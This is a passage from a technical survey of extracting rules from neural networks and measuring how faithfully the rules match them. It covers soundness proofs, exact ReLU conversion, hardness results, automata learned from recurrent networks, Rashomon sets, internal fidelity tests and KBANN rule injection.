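Removing parts one at a time can give limited evidence about how a unit works. Unit Z is active when at least two of A, C and F are true. If all three are true, removing any one leaves Z active, so the test finds no effect even though Z depends on all three. If only A and C are true, removing either switches Z off. A rule anchored to A would therefore be "removing A matters when A and exactly one of C and F are true". That rule correctly predicts the effect of removing A, but it can't compute Z on its own. MechaRule's 399 rules are of the same kind. They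 predict when removing a neuron would change a model's success or failure, so even if they all scored perfectly, together they couldn't do the model's arithmetic.

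## Rule sets with exact or guaranteed agreement

Only a proof can guarantee that a rule set and a predictor agree on every possible input. The proof must show that the rule set is both sound and complete. A rule set is sound if every rule is true of the predictor, so that whenever the rules give an answer, the predictor gives the same one. It is complete if every prediction follows from the rules. A sound and complete rule set is equivalent to the predictor, so its fidelity is 100% on any evaluation distribution.

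The rule "If income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, approve" is unsound for the bank's neuron, because the neuron refuses applicant C. Changing the income condition to "above 60" makes the rule sound but far from complete, because the neuron also approves people with more debt, such as applicant B.

An empty rule set is sound too, since it never gives a wrong answer, so a claim of soundness means little without the share of inputs that the rules cover. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call this share "completeness". It is separate from soundness, because rules can cover every input and still be wrong about some. If sound rules cover 84% of inputs, their fidelity is at least 84%, whatever default answer the analyst picks for the rest.

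Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved that their extraction algorithm is sound and complete for a restricted class of networks, which they call regular. The algorithm puts the input vectors in a partial order so that it can test fewer of them. For example, if raising an input can only push the output up, and a vector already switches the output on, there is no need to test the same vector with that input raised. Other networks contain regular subnetworks, so the algorithm extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them. The combined rules are still sound, meaning that they never contradict the network, but D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledged in an earlier report on the method that they are no longer complete, so they may not account for all of the network's behaviour.

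### Proving a rule by propagating ranges

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) proves rules one at a time by validity interval analysis. The method gives each unit a range that its activation must lie in, and narrows the ranges until they stop changing or contradict each other. To prove a rule such as "if the inputs lie in this box, approve", Thrun assumes that some input in the box leads to a refusal. If the ranges then contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule is sound.

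Suppose the bank switches to a network with two hidden units that uses only income and debt:

h₁ = max(0, income − 30)

h₂ = max(0, debt − 5)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 10

It approves if the score is above zero. (Thrun's units have an S-shaped activation. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, makes the arithmetic easier, and the method only needs an activation that never falls as its input rises.)

To test the rule "If income is at least 60 and debt is at most 10, approve", we assume that its conditions hold but the output is a refusal. The forward pass works from the inputs to the output. It shows that h₁ is at least 30 and h₂ is between 0 and 5, so the score is at least 30 − 10 − 10 = 10. A refusal needs a score of zero or less, so the assumption is contradicted and the rule is sound.

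If the income condition is only "at least 40", h₁ is at least 10 and the score can be as low as −10, so there is no contradiction yet. The backward pass then computes what a refusal requires. A score of zero or less means that h₁ is at most 10 + 2h₂. Since h₂ is at most 5, h₁ is at most 20 and income is at most 50. Any exception to the rule must therefore have an income between 40 and 50. One such exception is an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, whose score is −10. The same calculation proves the rule for incomes above 50.

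In larger networks, Thrun finds the ranges by linear programming, which calculates the highest and lowest values that a linear expression can take under linear constraints. His analysis handles one layer at a time, so it can fail to prove a rule that is true. Suppose three hidden units compute x, y and x + y from two inputs between 0 and 1, and the output is the third unit minus the other two, plus 0.5. The output is then always 0.5. But the analysis keeps only a separate range for each unit, so it can't exclude the case where the first two are at 1 and the third is at 0, which would make the output −1.5. It therefore finds no contradiction and can't prove that the output is positive, although it always is.

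Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned to predict where the tip of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its joints. The rules had to describe which joint settings are safe, meaning that the tip stays clear of the table. Thrun started from random settings and enlarged the box around each one for as long as the proof still worked. One rule ended up with only two of its original ten limits and covered 17.1% of all settings. Coverage then grew more and more slowly:

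| Number of rules | Share of settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so no finite number of boxes can cover every setting. This is the same staircase problem that TREPAN's trees have, but sound rules leave gaps where the trees would make errors. The proofs also apply only to the network, which is an approximate model of the arm, so a setting that the network provably classes as safe could still send the real arm into the table.

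### Exact conversion and its size

Rules that are both sound and complete can be extracted from ReLU networks. A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. A decision tree can therefore test whether each unit in the first layer is on, then each unit in the second, and so on. Every test is a linear inequality in the inputs, because the earlier tests show which units in the previous layers are on. A last test compares the resulting score with the cut-off.

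For the bank's two-unit network, the tree simplifies to two rules:

1. If debt is at most 5, approve when income is above 40.
2. If debt is above 5, approve when income is above 30 + 2 × debt.

These match the network on every possible applicant.

With n units, the tree can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Many of these are impossible when there are few inputs. A single layer of 20 units on three inputs, for instance, can divide the input space into at most 1,351 regions, compared with about a million combinations. Depth is more of a problem. Consider the function

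t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

The function t needs two units. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer of two units can apply t again, which doubles the number of rises and falls. After L layers, the output crosses ½ exactly 2ᴸ times. If the predictor approves whenever the output is above ½, any exact tree needs a split for each crossing. The tree therefore needs 1,024 splits for ten layers and more than a million for twenty, although the larger network has only 40 units. Oblique conditions don't help, since there is only one input. A language with intermediate variables could describe the function in a few lines, but those lines would be the network written out.

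Trained networks are usually less extreme than this, but their exact rule sets can still be very long. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules converts ReLU networks with categorical inputs into exact rule lists. It finds the conditions under which each unit in the first layer is on, then combines them layer by layer and drops contradictory combinations. Lal and Mithal applied it to small networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also tried a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

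| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in exact list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On Adult, the last 0.8% of fidelity requires more than 12,000 additional rules. On Nursery, going from 98.5% to 100% requires only 38 more, but without them the list misses nearly half of the network's errors. Some of the length is avoidable, because NN2Rules always processes the inputs in the same order, which often splits one natural rule into several.

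### Why short exact rules are hard to find

A better algorithm might find a much shorter exact rule set, but even checking a given one is hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The result covers rules with conditions on single inputs, oblique rules and m-of-n rules. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the rules hold for every network unless P = NP.

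The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. A small group of units computes each clause, and the network's output reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore sound exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and deciding whether a puzzle has no solution is as hard as any problem in co-NP.

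The same network shows that the smallest exact rule set is hard to find. If the puzzle has no solution, the shortest exact rule for when the output reaches 1 is "never". A fast algorithm for finding the smallest exact rule set would therefore also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Finding that rule set is probably even harder than solving the puzzle. Umans proved in 1998 that finding the smallest equivalent of an ordinary if-then rule set is complete for a class of problems one level above NP. Any such rule set is easy to write as a small network with one unit per rule, so starting from a network is at least as hard. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier.

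### Changing the predictor so that exact rules exist

Some predictors have no exact rule set of any length in the chosen language. Neural-LP, a 2017 model, learns rules for adding missing facts to a database, such as the rule that a brother of a child's parent is the child's uncle. It gives each chain of links a confidence and adds this up over every match in the data. Suppose it predicts a fact when the total is above 0.5, and each match of some chain contributes 0.3. Two matches are enough but one is not. In Datalog, the language of the extracted rules, a rule applies as soon as it has one match. Including a rule for this chain would make the rule set unsound, and leaving it out would make it incomplete.

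In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik prove that no extraction procedure can avoid this problem for every Neural-LP model. On their benchmarks, the extracted rules produced only a fraction of the facts the models predicted. They therefore change the model to take the largest contribution instead of the sum. Extraction is then always sound and complete, and the changed models predicted about as well as the originals.

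Graph neural networks combine information from an item's neighbours in a graph. Some of them have no equivalent rule set in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average this information over the neighbours. One such network outputs "yes" exactly when at least half of an item's neighbours have a certain property, a condition that first-order logic can't express.

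A graph neural network that averages over neighbours may still have sound rules. If none of its weights are negative, Morris and Horrocks can prove a simple rule sound with a single run of the network. They build a small graph that just satisfies the rule's conditions and check whether the network outputs the rule's conclusion. The neighbours in this graph have no properties, so the averages are as low as possible, and adding facts cannot lower the output. The method works for rules about an item's own properties and about whether it has neighbours of a given kind. Within a broad class of rules that additional facts never overturn, every sound rule follows from simple ones like these, because adding enough neighbours without properties can dilute any average. Morris and Horrocks found that some of the sound rules in trained networks were nonsensical, which revealed faults in the networks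 despite their good test scores.

A network without the restriction on weights may have no sound rules. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that a standard network that sums over neighbours provably had none after ordinary training, even on ideal datasets. Setting all negative weights to zero produced many sensible sound rules, but the restricted networks did poorly on data in which new facts sometimes cancel an earlier conclusion.

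*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, from September 2026, restricts the weights much further, so that each unit is itself a logical operation. Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, with these definitions:

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

not x = 1 − x

These operations are all sums cut off at 0 and 1, so a unit whose activation has the same cutoffs can compute them exactly. Its weights must be −1, 0 or 1, and its bias, here a number added to the weighted sum, must also fit. If p weights are positive and n are negative, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an "and" and a bias of n makes it an "or", with the negatively weighted inputs negated. When every unit meets these conditions, one can read an exactly equivalent formula off the network. On MONK-3, a small artificial dataset about robots, the formula read off one network was "not (body shape or jacket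 colour)", with a test accuracy of 97.2%.

The conditions can fail in two ways. Training may not bring the weights close enough to whole numbers, which leaves no formula to read. With the paper's main training method, the weights got close enough in all ten runs on MONK-3, but in only six of ten on a mushroom dataset and in none on a breast cancer dataset. Two other methods force the weights to whole numbers every time, but the biases often don't match either "and" or "or". For example, a unit with true-or-false inputs x, y and z and three weights of 1 would need a bias of −2 for "and" or 0 for "or". With a bias of −1, it computes "at least two of x, y and z".

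In such a case, the method splits the unit into two-input operations and keeps the closest match. The best formulas it can find here, such as "(x and y) or z", are wrong on one of the eight input combinations. For this formula, the error occurs when only z is true. The paper measures similarity as e to the power of minus the average error, which gives 0.88. The error is averaged over a fixed grid of inputs, so this score could be much too optimistic for a bank where applicants with only z are common. A longer formula that uses each input twice, "(x and y) or (x and z) or (y and z)", would match the unit on all eight combinations.

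The paper also presents a five-input formula for heart disease with a reported test accuracy of 85%. Every unit in that network meets the conditions, so the formula is exact, although the paper elsewhere describes MONK-3 as the only exact case. The 85% is harder to believe, because the paper's main results give exactly 60.0% for all ten runs of the same training method on that dataset. Accuracy was generally low. No method averaged more than 67% on the mushroom dataset, whose two classes are equally common.

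### Guarantees that allow some disagreement

When exact agreement takes too much computation, limiting the disagreement may be enough. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Wei and colleagues (2022), proposes calculating the largest difference between a model and a trusted reference in a chosen region. Suppose an analyst describes the scores of the bank's original neuron with the rule "if income is at least 60, the score is 1.5". The region covers incomes from 60 to 100, debts up to 20 and up to ten years in the job. The neuron's score is linear, so its lowest and highest values, −1 and 5, are at corners of the region. The largest disagreement is therefore 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, for an applicant with an income of 100, no debt and ten years in the job.

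This guarantee covers every input in the region, however rare, and doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. But the calculation requires access to the predictor's structure. Wei and colleagues can do it exactly for single trees and linear models, but may only get bounds for large ensembles of trees.

Random queries support a weaker guarantee, which computer scientists call probably approximately correct (PAC). It states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rules disagree with the predictor on at most a share ε of inputs. For a single rule set chosen in advance, this is essentially the 3/n limit. It also extends to an analyst who searches through H candidates and keeps one that has no mismatches. A candidate whose true disagreement is above ε survives n independent cases with a probability below e^(−εn). The chance that any of the H candidates is bad and survives is therefore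 below H × e^(−εn). Making this at most δ requires

n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To guarantee 99% agreement with 95% confidence, a search through a million candidate rule sets needs 1,681 cases, compared with about 300 for a single rule set. Like the 3/n limit, this guarantee applies only to average agreement over the evaluation distribution, not to agreement within each group.

Conformal prediction provides a margin of error for each output. Suppose rules predict a network's credit scores, and an analyst measures the gap between the predicted and actual network scores on 99 cases not used to fit the rules. The 95th smallest gap becomes the margin. For a new case from the same distribution, the network's score has at least a 95% chance of being within that margin of the rules' score.

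Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, used a related technique, Venn-Abers prediction, to estimate the fidelity of each leaf of an extracted tree. They trained a network on two thirds of the training data, fitted a tree to the network's predictions, and kept the remaining third for calibration. For each new case, they fitted a rising curve that converts the tree's score into the probability that the network predicts the positive class. They did this once with the new case labelled positive and once with it labelled negative, and the two resulting probabilities form an interval.

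One of their networks predicted whether molecules would block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. The tree's rule for molecules with a low value on a solubility measure had an estimated fidelity of 96% to 100%. For another rule the estimate was 45% to 66%, so the tree explained almost nothing about the network there. Across 25 other datasets, the fidelity estimates of uncalibrated trees were six percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on the worst dataset. With calibration, the average error was less than one point.

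Calibration shows the user where a tree's fidelity is low, but it doesn't raise mean fidelity, which was about 88% with or without it. Johansson and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that a user would "always know exactly how well" the tree approximates the network for every instance. An interval describes a group of cases with similar scores, and a single case in that group may be an exception. The interval also becomes unreliable if new cases come from a different distribution.

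### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state, so an automaton is the natural rule set for them. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, points out that if the units can take only finitely many values, listing the states converts the network exactly into a finite automaton. With continuous values, an exact finite automaton may not exist. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the number of states is finite in practice, but a state of 100 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values, too many to list.

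Early methods grouped similar network states into clusters and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. According to *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, the shortcuts that made clustering computationally feasible could reduce fidelity, perhaps even on the training set. The paper's method instead infers the automaton only from the network's observed behaviour.

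Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) combined the two ideas using L*, a learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which takes one run of the network. L* uses the results to decide which beginnings of strings need separate states. For instance, a network that recognises email addresses should reject both "a" and "a@", but adding "b.com" makes only the second one valid, so the two need different states. Once L* has a candidate automaton, an equivalence query checks whether it agrees with the network on all strings. If it doesn't, L* needs a counterexample to improve the automaton.

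Given correct answers to its queries, L* always finds the smallest exact automaton, if a finite one exists. But a network and an automaton can't be compared on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore divide the network's state space into a few regions, which gives a rough second automaton, and compare it with the one from L*. When the two conflict on a string, they run the network on it. If the network disagrees with L*'s automaton, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and they divide them further.

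One of their networks had learned to recognise simplified email addresses and was right on every training and test example. The search still found short strings that it wrongly accepted, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. Each such counterexample is certain because running the network confirms it. If the search finds no conflict, the automaton matches only a rough version of the network, which doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent. Testing random strings instead of searching can give a PAC guarantee, but hardly any random strings look like email addresses, so the guarantee would cover few of the inputs that matter.

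Membership queries need only a network's outputs, so L* can also query a transformer. Comparing states is harder with a transformer because it keeps information about every earlier symbol in its context and therefore has no fixed-size state to divide into regions.

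## When rules give the same answers for different reasons

A proof that rules are equivalent to a predictor covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur in practice, so the outputs of both must depend on the inputs in the same way. But most fidelity scores come from a sample of realistic inputs, on which rules can match every output while relying on a different feature from the one the predictor uses.

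### Two features that always coincide

Suppose the bank's application form also asks whether the applicant has a permanent employment contract and pays into a company pension. Local employers enrol all their permanent staff, and only them, in a pension, so 600 of the last 1,000 applicants have both and 400 have neither. The bank trains a new predictor, which approves everyone with a permanent contract and ignores the rest of the form. An analyst extracts this rule: "If the applicant pays into a company pension, approve; otherwise, refuse."

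The rule matches the predictor on all 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 100% and kappa is 1. Fidelity is also 100% in every subgroup and on all of the predictor's mistakes, where TREPAN's trees did badly. A larger sample wouldn't help, because no applicant has one feature without the other.

To expose the difference, the analyst has to change one feature and keep the other fixed. If the analyst reverses the pension answer on all 1,000 forms, every decision by the rule changes and the predictor's decisions stay the same, so fidelity on the altered forms is zero.

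The difference could soon matter. Suppose a new law lets temporary staff join company pensions, and 15% of next year's applicants have a pension but no permanent contract. The rule approves all of them but the predictor refuses them, so fidelity drops to 85%. If a refused applicant joins a pension scheme because of the rule, the predictor will refuse them again.

### Many rule sets with the same fidelity

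The pension rule has company. Two other rules also match the predictor on every past applicant:

| Contract | Pension | Share of past applicants | Predictor | "Pension" | "Contract and pension" | "Contract or pension" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60% | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| no | no | 40% | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | 0% | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
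| no | yes | 0% | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

Two combinations of features don't appear in the data. A rule can approve or refuse each of them, so four rules have perfect fidelity, including the predictor's own. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 combinations, and 1,000 test cases cover at most 1,000 of them. Rules that differ only on the untested combinations get the same score. A preference for short rules eliminates nearly all of these candidates, but it doesn't separate "pension" from "contract", because the two rules are equally short.

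Real features can coincide just as closely. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes two breast-tumour rules with the same conditions on perimeter and concavity. One also has a condition on variation in radius and the other on variation in area, but both select exactly the same patients. The rules came from fitting the same kind of classifier with different sets of features.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) credits the idea to Breiman and defines it as the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but differ in form. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), such models often give conflicting scores for how much each feature matters.

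Algorithms can now list all the near-optimal models of some kinds, and *Falling Trees* (2026) cites examples for small decision trees, rule lists and rule sets. These algorithms search for accurate models, but an analyst could apply them to the predictor's answers to find every small tree whose fidelity is within, say, one percentage point of the best. The number of trees found would overstate their variety, because many trees in such lists divide the inputs in exactly the same way, as *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) points out. For example, a tree that tests income before debt may be equivalent to one that tests debt first, in which case the two don't give different reasons for their answers.

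When the trees differ, fidelity can't settle which one to show people, and someone who wants to hide discrimination could pick the one that looks most innocent. Choosing between them requires a measure of internal fidelity, which is agreement in what the outputs depend on. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) contrast this with external fidelity, which is agreement in the outputs alone, and credit the distinction to Messalas and colleagues.

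### Comparing importance rankings

A common approach is to rank the features by importance, once for the predictor and once for the rules, and compare the rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If the predictor's ranking is income, debt, years and the rules' ranking is debt, income, years, two of the three pairs agree and tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a variant that counts how many of the top few features the two rankings share.

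The comparison can't be better than the importance scores it uses. SHAP, for instance, divides each prediction among the features according to how much the expected output changes as each feature becomes known. One version fills in the unknown features independently, so it creates applicants with a contract and no pension. It attributes the predictor's decisions entirely to the contract and the rule's entirely to the pension, which exposes the difference. Another version uses only combinations that occur in the data, where knowing one feature reveals the other, so each gets half the credit for both the predictor and the rule. The rankings then agree perfectly although the two decisions depend on different features. The first version does better here, but only by running the predictor on people who don't exist, and Slack and colleagues' attack exploits that kind of query.

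Feature rankings also leave out thresholds and the direction of each feature's effect. Debt can rank first both for a predictor that refuses people with debt above 10 and for a rule that refuses people with debt above 50.

Bonasera and Carrizosa note that importance scores can be misleading when features are correlated. For random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, they propose counting the trees that share at least one condition with the extracted rules. They tested four extraction methods on forests of 500 trees, allowing up to 15 rules on 22 regression datasets and up to four on 14 classification datasets. In the table, disagreement is mean squared error on standardised outputs for regression and the share of mismatched answers for classification. The F1 score measures the overlap between the features in the rules and the forest's most important 5% of features.

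| Method | Disagreement, regression | Trees sharing a condition, regression | Disagreement, classification | Trees sharing a condition, classification | F1, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonasera and Carrizosa's | 0.047 | 73% | 10.7% | 36% | 0.55 |
| RuleFit | 0.047 | 61% | 9.7% | 18% | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 0.092 | 31% | 5.4% | 6% | 0.57 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.065 | 51% | 17.9% | 11% | 0.15 |

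On regression, the first two methods have the same external fidelity, but one represents noticeably more of the forest. On classification, the rules from SIRUS match the forest's answers most often but share a condition with the fewest trees.

I wouldn't conclude from this that SIRUS explains the forest worst.

It also has the highest F1, so the two measures of internal fidelity contradict each other. Counting shared conditions is lenient because a single condition is enough to represent a whole tree, but strict because the thresholds must be identical. On one dataset, RuleFit split a feature at 57.95 and SIRUS split it at 57.97, and the count would treat those as unrelated conditions. Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method explicitly favours rules whose conditions recur throughout the forest, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

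### Comparing responses to changed inputs

A more direct test is to alter an input, run both the rules and the predictor on it, and compare how their outputs change. The result depends on how those changes are scored. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) averages the relative change in the predicted probability over many altered inputs, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 100% and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 as 12.5%, although both are ten percentage points.

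Another option, described in *Unifying VXAI*, is to compare counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would reverse the decision. Applicant D from the first section has an income of 25, a debt of 12 and four years in the job, and both the bank's original neuron and its rules refuse the loan. Raising the income alone to just over 48 would reverse the neuron's decision. Under the rules, D needs an income of at least 40 and a debt below 10. If D only just meets both conditions, the neuron's score is still about −0.2 and the bank refuses again, so the rules match the neuron's decision on D's original application but not the change needed to reverse it.

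Chlenski and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind, on pairs of language models rather than rules. They used eleven fairly old models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each model's log-odds changed. They then calculated two squared correlations for each pair of models, one between their log-odds and one between the effects of the deletions.

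| Questions | Median r², predictions | Median r², effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models agree much more on answers than on what drives them. Noise doesn't explain the 0.451, since repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913. Shuffled effects gave 0.175. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects was only 0.168.

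But the gap nearly disappears once the true answer is held fixed. Over all the questions, the distance between the "true" and "false" clusters raises the correlation between predictions, as it did for Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o. The effect of a deletion is the difference between two runs on the same question, so that distance cancels out. When both models are right, the gap reverses. Part of this reversal comes from the selection, which keeps only log-odds of one sign and so narrows their range, and Chlenski and colleagues treat it only as a diagnostic. The table is better read as showing moderate agreement on the effects throughout, with the 0.718 overstating how well the predictions agree.

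These numbers don't apply to extracted rules, which are far simpler than a language model and are fitted to the predictor they describe. An analyst can still use the same method by deleting the same sentence from the input to both the rules and the predictor. The analyst can also calculate fidelity separately for each true label to see how much of it comes from both being right. The closest evidence about rules is J-Miner's deletion test, in which the rules matched the classifier's answers much more often than they predicted how it responded to deletions.

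Agreement on reasons also varies a lot from case to case. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often the passage sentence with the largest effect on Qwen 2.5-14B also had the largest effect on GPT-4o. The rate was 82% in the third of cases where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on word overlap. In the other cases, it was 47%. Selecting the cases where Qwen's answer was most confident didn't improve agreement.

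The main weakness of changing inputs is that the changed inputs may be unrealistic. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that deletions may have side effects because a passage with a missing sentence can read oddly. Burger therefore recommends checking the validity of the altered inputs separately from fidelity. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a difference between the rule and the predictor. If the analyst removes the pension from the 600 approved applicants, the rule "contract or pension" still approves them all, as the predictor does. Only adding a pension to the refused applicants reveals the difference.

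### Changing internal parts

Two models can respond identically to every change in the input and still compute their answers differently. Detecting the difference requires intervening inside the predictor, as MechaRule does when it removes neurons. The rules must also refer to internal parts so that the intervention can test them.

The rules that Biloš and colleagues studied do refer to internal parts of the models. TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra are tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the candidate rule is a weighted vote. At layer 9, the network gives each labelled row an attention weight, which controls how much that row contributes to the processing of the new one. The rule adds up the weights for each label. If past loans with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 were repaid and one with a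 weight of 0.1 was not, the vote gives "repaid" a probability of 90%. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's final internal states over the rows with each label. Biloš and colleagues call these averages prototypes, and the rule gives the new row the label whose prototype is nearest.

The standard for a "faithful surrogate" sets limits on correlation, accuracy and kappa, and also requires a rule to survive an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule. However, the detailed breakdown shows that the reported passes (40 of 49 datasets for the vote on TabPFNv2 and 43 for the prototype rule on TabICLv2) reflect only the correlation and accuracy tests. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, a larger gap than the 4.5 points that disqualified Mitra's.

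The correlation test is also lenient, because rescaling doesn't change a correlation. The prototype rule gives the same label as TabICLv2 92% of the time, but the average gap between the rule's confidence and its accuracy is 46 percentage points, compared with 4 for the network.

In the transplant test, Biloš and colleagues applied each rule to the internal states of the other networks:

| Network | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the prototype rule |
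|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

Swapping the rules between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 loses 33 to 40 points. Yet the two networks give the same label 93% of the time, so their outputs alone give little sign that they need different rules. The vote taken from TabPFNv2 matches TabICLv2's labels 86.2% of the time, almost as often as it matches TabPFNv2's own (87.4%).

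The transplant test doesn't single out one rule for each network, though. On TabICLv2, a rule that looks up the five labelled rows with the most similar internal states reaches 85.6% and agrees with the network slightly more often than the prototype rule does. Biloš and colleagues prefer the prototype rule partly because it has no parameters to fit.

The intervention on TabPFNv2 replaced its layer 9 attention with equal weights for all rows. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about the same as always choosing the most common label. This shows that the attention is necessary, but the standard has a stronger requirement, that the rule still hold when only the parts it specifies are preserved. Many other parts are necessary too. In a test on ten datasets, switching off the feedforward block in any single layer reduced accuracy to about 41.5%, and the vote doesn't include those blocks.

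Biloš and colleagues therefore write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". They present the rules as simple descriptions of the networks' behaviour that further tests could refute, and they used the rules to design attacks. If TabPFNv2 acts like a vote among similar rows, then flipping the labels of the most central rows should lower its performance. If TabICLv2 compares distances to prototypes, then replacing every value with its rank in the column should lower its performance, because ranks destroy distances. TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points under the first attack and TabICLv2 lost 10.1 under the second, both more than an ordinary small network lost when refitted to the same corrupted tables. But each attack lowered the other network's performance nearly as much (3.3 and 8.0 points). The results support the idea that both networks rely on similarity between rows, but they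 don't favour the more specific account in which TabPFNv2 acts like a vote and TabICLv2 uses prototypes.

Comparing internal parts without intervening on them is even less informative. Attention to the different parts of a prompt was very similar across the open models that Chlenski and colleagues tested, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how deletions affected another model's answer, with a median r² of 0.002.

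## Injecting rules into a predictor and measuring compliance

Designers who want a predictor to follow a set of rules can build the rules into the network's structure, penalise violations during training, or constrain the output layer so that violations cannot occur. The first two methods do not guarantee compliance.

### Rules as weights and modules

KBANN, a method from 1990, translates if-then rules directly into a neural network. Each rule becomes a unit, and each of its conditions becomes a link. The weights depend on a setting called ω. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2023) give its default value as 4 in *Knowledge injection of Datalog rules via Neural Network Structuring with KINS*. Towell and Shavlik extracted m-of-n rules from networks that began as KBANN translations.

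A condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and one that must be false gets −ω. The unit's threshold has to lie between the weighted sum when every condition holds and the highest sum when one of them fails. If p conditions must be true, these sums are pω and (p − 1)ω, and the midpoint is

threshold = (p − ½) × ω

For the bank's rule "If income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, approve", both weights are 4 and the threshold is 6.

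| Conditions that hold | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

If several rules have the same conclusion, any one of them should be enough, so the unit that combines them has a threshold of ω/2.

The translation is only approximate, because a true conclusion has an activation of 0.88 instead of 1. Suppose a rule has five conditions, each the conclusion of another rule with an activation of 0.88. The weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, just below the threshold of 18, so the conclusion comes out false although all five conditions are true. Raising ω from 4 to 6 fixes this case, but it also pushes activations closer to 0 and 1, where training changes the weights more slowly.

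Training then adjusts the weights to fit the data, so the trained network may no longer obey the rules. KBANN can add a penalty equal to the total change in the weights since the start, but this is a poor measure of rule violations. Raising the income weight from 4 to 6.1 makes a high income sufficient for approval on its own, which contradicts the bank's other rule, "Otherwise, refuse". Doubling both weights and the threshold moves the weights much further but changes no decision.

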